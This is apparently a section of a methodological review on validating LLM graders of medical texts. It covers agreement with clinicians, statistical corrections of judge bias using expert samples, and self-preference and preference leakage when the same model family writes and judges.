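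When agreement is measured by kappa, the jury's lead nearly disappears for diagnosis and safety. The jury ranked the answers better than the second panel did, but on average it scored them about one point lower than the first panel did. On a five-point scale, one point separates an answer that a hospital would accept from one that it would investigate. Bassett and colleagues therefore report the jury's scores both as given and corrected using the specialists' ratings.

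Lists of possible diagnoses produced the lowest kappas for both the jury and the second panel. The two groups of specialists barely agreed on them, probably because specialists value different things in a list. One might reward a list for including a rare but deadly disease, while another might mark it down for padding. Written rules about length, order and dangerous alternatives would probably raise agreement by giving the grader specific criteria to check.

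The jury's surprisingly good result for reasoning may not measure reasoning. According to the study's methods, the jury had neither the patient's record nor the specialists' reasoning for comparison. The scores for diagnosis and reasoning also correlated at 0.85. This could be because models that diagnose correctly also reason well, or because the jury gave high marks for reasoning whenever the diagnosis was right. To tell which, an evaluator can give the jury correct diagnoses supported by false reasoning. For example, if a report reaches "acute stress disorder" by claiming that Kowalska has had nightmares for six months, the reasoning score should fall while the diagnosis score stays high.

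Errors in the answer key affect all these scores. Bassett and colleagues gave their two most senior panels the 20 cases, out of 300, on which the specialists and the AI models disagreed most, along with both diagnoses. The results suggest that the models' shared diagnosis was often better than the specialists'. In those cases, the jury gave good answers low scores because they differed from the key. Such extreme cases don't show how common the problem is. Still, a hospital should have clinicians review a sample of the answers that a grader rejects.

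### Harm is easier to rate in small pieces

Lopez and colleagues used a model for matching but had clinicians rate harm. The researchers had written 259 plausible but mistaken recommendations, and clinicians sorted them into five levels, from no harm to death, using World Health Organization definitions. Two clinicians independently rated 114 of them. They chose the same level for 78.1% (kappa 0.72), and their weighted kappa was 0.88, which means most of their disagreements were between neighbouring levels. When the two differed, the researchers kept the more severe rating.

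This is far better agreement than the two Johannesburg panels reached on safety. Here, each clinician rated one recommendation at a time, using definitions that tied each level to a consequence, such as whether the patient would need life-saving treatment. The Johannesburg specialists rated the risk of following a whole set of diagnoses. Safety ratings are therefore not necessarily unreliable, and a hospital could ask a grader about each recommendation in a report separately.

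Without a reference answer, models seem to be too lenient about safety. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had people and four models decide whether 50 answers were appropriate. The three human raters agreed fairly well (kappa 0.64), but one clinician approved 52% of the answers and another 70%. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician:

| Grader | Disagreements in which the model was more lenient | Disagreements in which it was stricter |
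|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini | 12 | 3 |
| Grok | 10 | 4 |

Random errors would be about equally common in both directions. The size of the bias depends on which clinician is the standard. Measured against the more lenient clinician, the models would seem much less permissive, and 50 answers are too few to say which clinician is more typical.

### No grader is strict everywhere

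*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight graders with physicians on five clinical tasks and found that how severely a model graded depended on the task. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the answers 74% on average, while GPT-5 gave them 59%. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 was the most generous of the three commercial models, and Gemini marked lower than the physicians. All the graders scored the same answers with the same rubric.

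A hospital that tests a grader on diagnosis can't assume that it will grade treatment equally strictly. The hospital also can't adopt another hospital's correction for GPT-5 without checking that the task, rubric and prompt are the same. Changing the prompt alone can change the grades considerably. Li, Li and colleagues describe a model that examined medical students and marked too generously until it was instructed to be stricter.

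Whether the grader had a reference answer may explain some of these differences. The Johannesburg jury, which compared each answer with a reference, was too strict, while the models that judged safety under missing information had no reference and were too lenient. A grader with a reference can mark down any departure from it, including harmless ones. Without one, the grader has to notice when an answer omits an essential question or warning, which is easy to overlook in a fluent reply. This explanation fits only part of the evidence, since Llama-4 Maverick was lenient in Ren's comparison even though it had written criteria. An evaluator could test it by grading the same answers with and without a reference and comparing the average scores.

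### Rankings and juries

Some evaluators avoid the problem of severity by asking only which of two answers is better. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists compare AI systems' answers to questions that clinicians had asked in practice. Several models then made the same comparisons with the systems' names hidden. The models generally ranked the same system first as the specialists did, but ordered the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models' judgments also produced wider margins of victory than the specialists' did.

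A jury of models did even worse, with an average correlation of −0.067. This is hard to reconcile with the review by Li, Li and colleagues, which found that juries were among the graders that agreed best with experts. In one study in the review, a jury of three models agreed with experts on 90% of items about the adequacy and safety of lung cancer care. The review's highest figure, 0.96, also came from a jury, which scored multiple-choice questions against clinical guidelines.

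Both results are possible because the benefit of a majority vote depends on how much the graders' mistakes overlap. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the hospital has paid three times as much for the same answers. If one grader is good and the other two share a bad habit, such as preferring long answers, those two outvote the good one. This may have happened in the comparison with specialists, where Gemini alone did much better than the jury.

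Clear rubrics probably help juries because they leave less room for the jurors' shared habits to affect the grades. The lung cancer graders had written definitions for each item, while the graders of clinical queries had to decide for themselves what made an answer better. A hospital can't tell whether a jury helps from how closely its members agree. In Johannesburg, the three jurors ranked the ten AI models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.89, yet together they were a point too strict. Before paying for a jury, a hospital should check on its own cases whether the jury agrees with clinicians better than its best member does.

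That check should cover each quality separately. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems' second opinions on difficult published cases. They consider automated grading promising but argue that it still needs physicians' ratings and validation for each criterion. They collected physicians' ratings for 110 cases, used them to calibrate a model on each criterion, and had the model grade 3,040 reports on another 190 cases.

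The framework separates eight qualities, including factual grounding, management and safety. A grader that matched clinicians on six and failed on two could still have a respectable overall score. If safety were one of the two, a hospital would be wrong to use the grader to assess safety, however well it checked facts.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of reference standard. Li, Li and colleagues describe a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but, with the same answers, agreed with the majority of experts on only 51%. If two of three clinicians consider a piece of advice unsafe and the third considers it safe, a grader that answers "safe" meets the first standard but not the second. A program that always answered "safe" would meet the first standard on every item except those that all three clinicians considered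 unsafe.

A hospital concerned about safety may not want either rule, because a majority can miss a dangerous drug interaction as easily as it can miss the ferry. Individual clinicians will sometimes raise a warning that the others accept once they hear it. The most useful figure would be the share of these warnings that the grader also raises.

The studies also compare models with very different human raters. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the physicians had an advantage because their own votes helped set the standard, but GPT-4o still did better. The second panel in Johannesburg had few cases and no records, so outperforming it was a weak test of the jury. To claim that a model is better than physicians, as researchers did in both studies, they need to compare it with physicians working under good conditions. A hospital replacing a hurried reviewer may reasonably use a less demanding comparison,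 but it should describe that comparison accurately.

Favourable and unfavourable studies also differ partly because they report different statistics. A favourable study may report that the model ranks answers correctly, while an unfavourable one may report that its scores are too high or too low. Both can be true of the same grader, as they were of the Johannesburg jury.

Comparisons within a single study best isolate the effect of the task, because the people and conditions stay roughly the same. In Qiu and colleagues' study, physicians disagreed with each other on 22% of diagnoses and 45% of criteria, and GPT-4o's agreement with the majority fell from 100% on diagnoses to 96% on criteria. The Johannesburg jury agreed with specialists less about lists of alternatives and safety than about diagnosis. These results suggest that agreement falls as the task requires more judgement, but no single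 study here covers the whole range of tasks from matching to safety.

A hospital could run the missing experiment on about 200 of its own reports, half of them with a known fault, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the timing or a recommendation that would harm the patient. Three clinicians with access to the full records would perform all four grading tasks on every report, and so would the model. A fourth clinician would grade the same reports using only the information the model receives. With 100 faulty reports, the hospital could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of faults the model catches.

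If the fourth clinician and the model both did much worse on safety than on matching, the likely cause would be missing information or a vague rubric, and a better model would not help much. If only the model did much worse on safety, it would lack something that clinicians have, and the hospital should keep clinicians grading safety. If the model ranked the reports as the clinicians did but consistently scored them higher or lower, the hospital could keep the model and correct its scores.

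## Correcting the model's scores with a sample of expert ratings

If a model scores notes too high or too low, the hospital can have experts rate a sample of the same notes, measure the model's error and correct for it. The correction works for averages and percentages, such as the share of notes in an archive that could identify a patient. It can't establish whether the score for Anna Kowalska's note is right, because the error on one note may be far from the average error.

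### Correcting a yes-or-no judgement

Suppose a hospital's model flags 12% of the notes in an archive as identifying and labels the rest safe. On notes that experts also judged, the model's *sensitivity* (the share of identifying notes that it flags) is 0.80, and its *specificity* (the share of safe notes that it labels safe) is 0.95.

If θ is the true share of identifying notes, the flags consist of 80% of the identifying notes and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones:

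0.12 = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

This simplifies to 0.07 = 0.75θ, so θ is 0.093, or 9.3%. For any flagged share *p*, the same steps give

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Out of 1,000 notes, the model would flag 120. About 75 of those would be correct and 45 would be false alarms, and the model would miss about 19 identifying notes.

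The hospital can't subtract 2.7 points from every result, because the model's error depends on the share of notes that are identifying. The model overestimates that share when it is below 20% and underestimates it when it is above 20%. If half the notes in another archive were identifying, the model would flag only 42.5% of the archive's notes, because it would miss more identifying notes than it wrongly flagged.

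The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. The model then flags identifying and safe notes at the same rate, so its flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, the small denominator magnifies every error. The result can also be negative. If the model flagged only 4% of the notes, when it would be expected to flag 5% by mistake even if every note were safe, the formula would give −1.3%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) write in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates occur often.

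### Why the error rates need error bars

The hospital only has estimates of the two error rates. Suppose the model flagged 40 of 50 notes that experts considered identifying and cleared 95 of 100 that they considered safe, then judged 1,000 other notes by itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the three sources of chance error in one variance:

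Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *q*₁ is sensitivity, *q*₀ is specificity, *n* is the number of notes that only the model judged, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of identifying and safe notes that experts judged. The table shows what happens when the hospital leaves some of this out:

| Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
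|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.0% | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| Corrected, with the error rates treated as exact | 9.3% | 6.6% to 12.0% |
| Corrected, with uncertainty in the error rates | 9.3% | 3.4% to 15.3% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain 9.3%. Judging more notes with the model would make it narrower but no more accurate. Lee and colleagues simulated a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For most true values, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the truth, while the corrected one did about 95% of the time. The version of the corrected interval they recommend also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. In this example, it runs from 1.9% to 14.9%.

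### Correcting an average score

Many ratings are on a scale, so there is no single sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that works for averages on any scale. Survey statisticians had long used a version of it, known as the difference estimator. For a mean score, it is

corrected average = model's average on the unrated notes + average of (expert − model) on the rated notes.

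Suppose the model gives an average risk of 2.1 to 900 notes that no expert has rated. On 50 other notes, chosen at random, the experts' scores average 0.4 higher than the model's. The corrected average is 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5.

To find its precision, the hospital needs three standard deviations. In this example, they are 1.2 for the experts' scores, 0.8 for the model's scores and 0.9 for the differences between them. The two parts of the estimate come from separate notes, so their variances add up:

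standard error = √(0.8²/900 + 0.9²/50) = √(0.0007 + 0.0162) = 0.130

With the 50 expert ratings alone, the standard error would be 1.2/√50 = 0.170. Lowering it to 0.130 without the model would take about (1.2/0.130)² = 85 expert ratings, so using the model saves about 35.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 differences. Even if the model scored a million more notes, the standard error would fall only to 0.127.

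This calculation depends on how consistent the model's bias is, not on how large it is. If the model scored every note 0.8 points too low, the differences would not vary and the correction would be nearly perfect. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.186, and the hospital would do better to ignore the model.

A tuned version avoids that problem by adjusting how much the model counts:

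corrected average = experts' average on the rated notes + λ × (model's average on the unrated notes − model's average on the rated notes)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert ratings. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of scores vary together. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.9, it is 0.94, so tuning λ changes almost nothing.

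The relationship between the model's scores and the experts' may also be curved. For example, the model might match the experts on obviously safe notes but score dangerous ones two points too low. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating the experts' average score separately for each score the model gives. In the paper's simulations, this produced narrower intervals than a single adjustment when the relationship was curved. But with only 50 rated notes and a five-point scale, the model may give some scores to too few notes to estimate the experts' average well.

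### Which correction to use

Prediction-powered inference also works for yes-or-no judgements, with "identifying" counted as 1 and "safe" as 0. Suppose experts judge 150 randomly chosen notes and the model from the first example judges those and 1,000 others. About 14 of the 150 would be identifying. The standard errors for the share of identifying notes would be approximately:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
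|---|---|
| Experts' 150 judgements alone | 2.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.9 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than using the experts' judgements alone. It uses those judgements only to estimate the model's error rates, even though judgements on a random sample of 150 notes are already good evidence of how many notes are identifying.

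Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large random samples unless the model is perfect. They also tested both methods on data where people chose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and 10% of the human choices served as the rated sample. The 90% intervals for how often people preferred one chatbot were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned prediction-powered inference. The gap would be smaller with a better judge, since the sensitivity and specificity of these judges added up to only 1.14 to 1.46, compared with 1.75 in the hospital's example.

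Rogan-Gladen is useful when the hospital has deliberately added identifying notes to the rated sample. In the earlier set of 50 identifying and 100 safe notes, the experts flagged 50 and the model flagged 45. Prediction-powered inference would add that difference of 3.3 percentage points to the model's 12%, as if it were typical. The result, 15.3%, would be further from the true share of 9.3% than the uncorrected estimate. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer because it uses separate error rates for identifying and safe notes.

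### How many expert ratings a model can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the possible saving depends on the correlation *r* between the experts' judgements and the model's. The corrected result is at most as precise as one based on

1 / (1 − *r*²)

times as many expert judgements, even if the model judges an unlimited number of cases. Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the system it evaluates. In that situation *r*² is at most 0.5, so a judge can at best halve the number of expert judgements needed. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

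- Every judgement is yes or no, and the experts' judgement counts as the truth.
- Experts judge a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and uses only the judgements, not what the texts contain.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system gets its own task right.

For example, suppose a diagnostic system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a grader agrees with clinicians on 80 of the 100. In the best case, the grader rejects all 20 wrong diagnoses and 20 of the 80 right ones. Then *r*² is 0.375, and 100 clinician judgements combined with the grader's scores give at most the precision of 160 clinician judgements alone. A grader that approves every diagnosis also agrees with clinicians on 80 cases but saves no clinician judgements, so the percentage of agreement is a poor guide to the saving.

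Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give graded scores, though only for prediction-powered inference. They also show that the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the judge was considerably stronger than the model it evaluated. The models they tested are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models used.

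The limit matters least when grading is much easier than the task, for example because the grader has an answer key, and it matters more when a grader rates the safety of advice without one.

Even a fairly accurate model may save little expert work when one answer is rare. The model that flags identifying notes is right about 94% of the time, which is more often than the theorem allows for. But its *r*² is only 0.45, so 100 expert judgements combined with its scores would be worth at most 182 without them.

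Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a rule of thumb based on simulations. A model is worth using when *r*² is at least 0.4, and below 0.2 the hospital should rely on the experts alone. To plan a study, the hospital can estimate the equivalent number of expert ratings as

*n* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)),

where *n* is the number of notes that experts rate and *N* is the total. In the example with 50 rated and 900 unrated notes, *r*² is 0.44 and the formula again gives about 85. With 30 rated notes out of 300 and an *r*² of 0.4, it gives 47, a gain of only 17 ratings. That may not justify the work of building and checking a judge.

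### When the correction fails

Both corrections require the model to make the same kinds of error on the rated notes as on the rest. If experts rate 50 notes from a depression clinic and the other 900 come from a trauma ward, the average difference between the experts' scores and the model's may not be the same for both groups. Rogan-Gladen still works when the rated sample has a different share of identifying notes, but not when those notes are easier to detect. If a hospital creates its identifying notes by inserting surnames, it will measure a high sensitivity that doesn't show how well the model detects notes that identify a patient through other details, such as a ferry.

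A random sample prevents this, but only if the hospital does not change the prompt afterwards. If staff reword the prompt to remove disagreements on the rated notes, the model will do better on those notes than on the others. Arawjo compares this to p-hacking and recommends developing the prompt on separate notes.

Using a single correction can mislead a hospital that is comparing two systems if the model is biased differently towards each. In Lim and Kim's study, the psychiatrists' average risk scores were 0.81 higher than GPT-5's for the plain rewrites but 0.12 lower for the graph method's texts. If a hospital pooled both kinds of text and added the same correction to each average, the gap between the methods would remain much smaller than the gap in the psychiatrists' scores. Even if the choice of cases explains part of the difference between GPT-5 and the psychiatrists, the hospital should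 estimate a separate correction for each method. Separate corrections also help if the model favours texts written by models from its own family.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them much less accurate. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but uncorrected verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one pair of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind. Its 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

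The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model at least put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and the interval still missed the true value. When a judge is this inaccurate, a better formula can't make up for having too few expert ratings.

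The correction can still be necessary when models agree well with experts. Arawjo had six models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. The averages agreed fairly well with trained raters' scores (weighted kappa = 0.66), but before correction they differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The trained raters' own scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 rated essays per topic, the difference in the models' scores was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of rated essays, and only 5% of them produced a significant difference.

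In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, false findings were often most common when agreement was high. This is probably because even a small bias shows up clearly when a judge's scores contain little noise.

### When the model version changes

A correction applies only to the model and prompt it was calculated for. Suppose the old version scored notes 0.4 points too low and its replacement scores them 0.1 points too high. If the hospital keeps adding 0.4, its averages will be half a point too high, which will look like a sudden rise in risk. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of model judges, warns that absolute scores are likely to shift more than choices between two answers when the judge model changes.

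When a hospital changes models, the expert ratings remain valid as long as the notes and the rating scale stay the same. Fiedler points out that the hospital can run the new model on the notes the experts have already rated and calculate a new correction without more expert work. It must also rescore all the unrated notes with the new model, because the new correction doesn't fit the old scores. A hospital that uses GPT-5 should run both the old and new models on the same notes before the old one becomes unavailable, so that it can tell whether later changes in the scores come from the notes or from the model.

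New expert ratings are necessary if the notes have changed, for example because the hospital has adopted a different rewriting method, or if staff looked at the old ratings while rewriting the prompt for the new model.

### Spending a fixed expert budget

When the goal is to estimate an average, experts should usually rate as many different notes as possible, once each. Suppose the differences between expert and model scores have a variance of 0.81, of which 0.30 comes from the individual expert's random error. The correction then has a standard error of 0.090 if experts rate 100 notes once each, and 0.115 if they rate 50 notes twice each. The hospital still needs some second ratings to find out how well its experts agree, and it should assign notes to experts at random so that one severe expert doesn't rate all the notes from one ward.

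For a yes-or-no judgement, the model's verdicts can guide the choice of which notes experts judge. Experts could judge 47 randomly chosen notes that the model flagged and 103 that it cleared. The hospital would then multiply the share of notes that experts found identifying in each group by that group's share of the archive, 0.12 for flagged notes and 0.88 for cleared ones, and add the results. In the running example, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the best method with a simple random sample. The weights are needed because flagged notes make up nearly a third of this sample but only 12% of the archive.

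If the hospital uses Rogan-Gladen instead, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten identifying and ten safe notes to get rough error rates, then dividing the budget according to

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)].

In the example, this gives 3.7 safe notes for every identifying one, or 118 safe and 32 identifying notes in a sample of 150. The standard error is then 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for an equal split. The sample includes more safe notes because they are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the total a lot.

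That split is wrong for a hospital deciding whether to release the notes the model clears. The decision depends on the miss rate, and 32 identifying notes are well short of the 59 calculated earlier. Before dividing the budget, the hospital should therefore decide whether it is estimating a rate or testing a safeguard.

A hospital that wants to compare two rewriting methods with 200 expert ratings might spend them like this:

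| Ratings | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 20 | Developing the prompt, on notes that the hospital doesn't use again |
| 120 | 60 randomly chosen histories, with both rewritten versions rated once |
| 30 | Second ratings of some of those texts |
| 30 | Held back for a new kind of note or a revised prompt |

This gives 60 rated texts per method. Arawjo recommends at least 30 and advises against any correction with fewer than 15. After about 30 histories, the hospital can calculate *r*² for each method. If *r*² is below 0.2, the experts' remaining time is better used to estimate the averages directly.

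### What to publish

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to document every change to the procedure. For a corrected score, a reader needs enough detail to repeat the calculation:

- the exact model version, its settings, the full prompt and the notes used to develop it;
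- how the hospital chose the notes for experts to rate, who the experts were, and how it combined their ratings when they disagreed;
- the raw paired ratings, with one row per text giving the model's score, each expert's score and the rewriting method;
- the uncorrected estimate, the corrected one with its interval, and the correction method, separately for each system compared;
- for yes-or-no judgements, the sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them.

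Hospitals can usually publish the paired ratings without publishing the patients' texts. These ratings are the most useful item to publish because others can use them to try a different correction or check whether the model's bias differs between the methods being compared. In Lim and Kim's study, the psychiatrists' 100 risk scores and GPT-5's 20 scores for the same texts would be enough to calculate how much GPT-5's bias differed between the two rewriting methods.

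## When the same model family writes and judges

A sample of expert ratings can show that a judge scores one system's texts too high, but not why. One possible reason is that the judge, or a close relative of it, helped to produce what it judges. Such a *circular evaluation* could easily happen at the hospital. For example, one of a company's models might rewrite Anna Kowalska's note, and another model from the same company might then check whether the rewrite is safe. There are four ways for an evaluation to become circular, and they call for different remedies:

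| The judge's other role | Why the result misleads | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| It, or a relative, wrote some of the texts | The judge gives higher scores to text that resembles its own | Related texts score too high |
| It, or a relative, rewrote the note | The judge misses what the rewriter missed | The count of remaining clues is too low |
| It wrote the test cases and their answers | The answer key contains the model's own mistakes | Systems that make the same mistakes score too high, and systems that avoid them score too low |
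| Its scores guided the system's development | The system acquires whatever raises the score | The score rises more than the quality |

### Does a model favour its own text?

Early studies of *self-preference* counted how often a model chose its own answer over another model's. This measure can't separate bias from merit, because the model's own answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared the judge's score with an independent "gold" judgement of the same text. Another solution is to have several models judge the same text, which holds its quality constant.

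*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favored their own answers, including two whose answers usually ranked near the bottom. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

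A small part of the 1.22 places is arithmetic, because a model that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all eight models raised their own answers equally, a rise of 1.07 places would produce the result. Hiding the writers' names does not help, since the effect was 0.09 places smaller when the names were shown.

Physicians have not finished reviewing these answers, so the study shows only that each model ranks its own answers higher than the other models do. The higher ranking may sometimes be right. For example, if only one model's training covered a rare drug interaction, that model could mention it in its answer and then correctly rank the answer above the rest.

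Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) added human judgements in *Who Judges Matters*. They tested four families of open models, with each model judging text from the other models in its family and from the other families, but not its own. Text received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Two people agreed on a verdict for 248 of the comparisons, and accounting for those verdicts barely changed the family effect. The two people agreed only moderately overall (kappa 0.48), so they may have missed some differences in quality.

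Familiarity probably explains part of the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and the judges assigned about twice the probability per piece to text from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61%. They didn't vary familiarity experimentally, so it may accompany the preference without causing it.

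Other researchers think that most of the measured self-preference comes from judges failing to recognise the better answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) recorded how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a better one. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer. A judge that can't recognise the better answer would make both errors equally often. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning, only 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

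Individual judges varied widely around that average. Some chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own, while several of the larger judges still clearly preferred their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality. The apparent preference came partly from two of its ten judges, which scored generously and barely distinguished good work from bad.

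A modest preference therefore seems to remain after the controls for some judges and tasks but not others. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the judge favours familiar text, a judge from another family may help. If it can't distinguish better text from worse, the hospital needs a more capable judge, because an equally weak one from another company would make as many errors.

Strict yes-or-no criteria don't reliably prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on the medical criteria in HealthBench. When an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was its own, and it overrated itself by about 4 points. For gpt-oss-120b, also made by OpenAI, the ratio was 1.00, meaning no self-preference. The reference standard was a majority vote of five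 models, including gpt-oss-120b itself, so these figures may understate the bias.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour text from a model that learned from the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe a chain of three models. A *generator* writes training examples, a *student* learns from them, and a judge scores the student. The student's scores may be too high if the judge is related to the generator in one of three ways:

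- *Same model:* one model does both jobs.
- *Descent:* one model is a further-trained version of the other, or learned from its output.
- *Same family:* the two share a design and much of their training data, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li, Sun and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions without earlier instruction training to avoid influence from other models. These smaller models answered 1,305 questions from two benchmarks, and the three large models judged pairs of their answers.

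For each student, let *w* be its win rate when its own teacher judges, and let *m* be the average of *w* and its win rate when the rival's teacher judges. The bias is

(*w* − *m*) / *m*,

and the *preference leakage score* is the average for the two students. Suppose two equally good students each win 62% of the time when their own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. The score is then (62 − 50)/50 = 24%.

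The actual scores were close to that for two of the three pairs of teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, they were 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were −0.1% and 1.7%.

The last result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. The score measures how much two judges' ratings differ in favour of their own students, so it will be near zero if both favour the same style, even if that style is no better. Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, but without human ratings the experiment can't show how much of the bias came from Gemini and how much from the other judge.

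The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the generator, using only Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between judge and generator | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
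| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

When one model was descended from the other, the effect was almost as harmful as when the same model wrote and judged, while belonging to the same family mattered much less. Small differences in the table mean little, because the score for using the same model was 28.7% on one benchmark and 18.4% on the other.

The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when students imitated whole answers, 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's choices between two answers, and −2.7% when they only saw four examples in the prompt. It rose with the share of model-written training examples, with no clear safe level. A hospital that trains its own small rewriting model on GPT's output should therefore worry about using GPT as the judge, more than one that only puts a few of GPT's rewrites in a prompt.

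Much of the preference seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

In a separate test, Li, Sun and colleagues compared a judge's choices with people's. They measured how much more often the judge made errors that favoured a related model than errors that favoured its rival. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 after they changed the prompt to counter the bias, and 18.7 after they paraphrased the answers. Asking the judge to reason first lowered it to 15.6. A correction calculated on a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3, the only large improvement.

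### When the rewriter checks its own work

Suppose a model rewrites Kowalska's note and removes her name, town and job but keeps the mention of her twin sister, because it treats details about relatives as harmless. If the same model then checks the rewrite, it will probably miss that detail again, which makes the note look safer than it is. This *shared blind spot* can occur even if the model has no preference for familiar style.

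The closest evidence comes from program code, where an objective test can show whether the writer made a mistake. Pombal and colleagues had models write programs and then judge whether programs would pass a series of tests. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it would pass if GPT-5 had written the program as if another model had. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was about six. The ratios are probably this large partly because the judges rarely made this error with other models' programs. They still fit a shared blind spot, since a misreading that leads a model to write a faulty program can also make the fault look correct when the model judges it.

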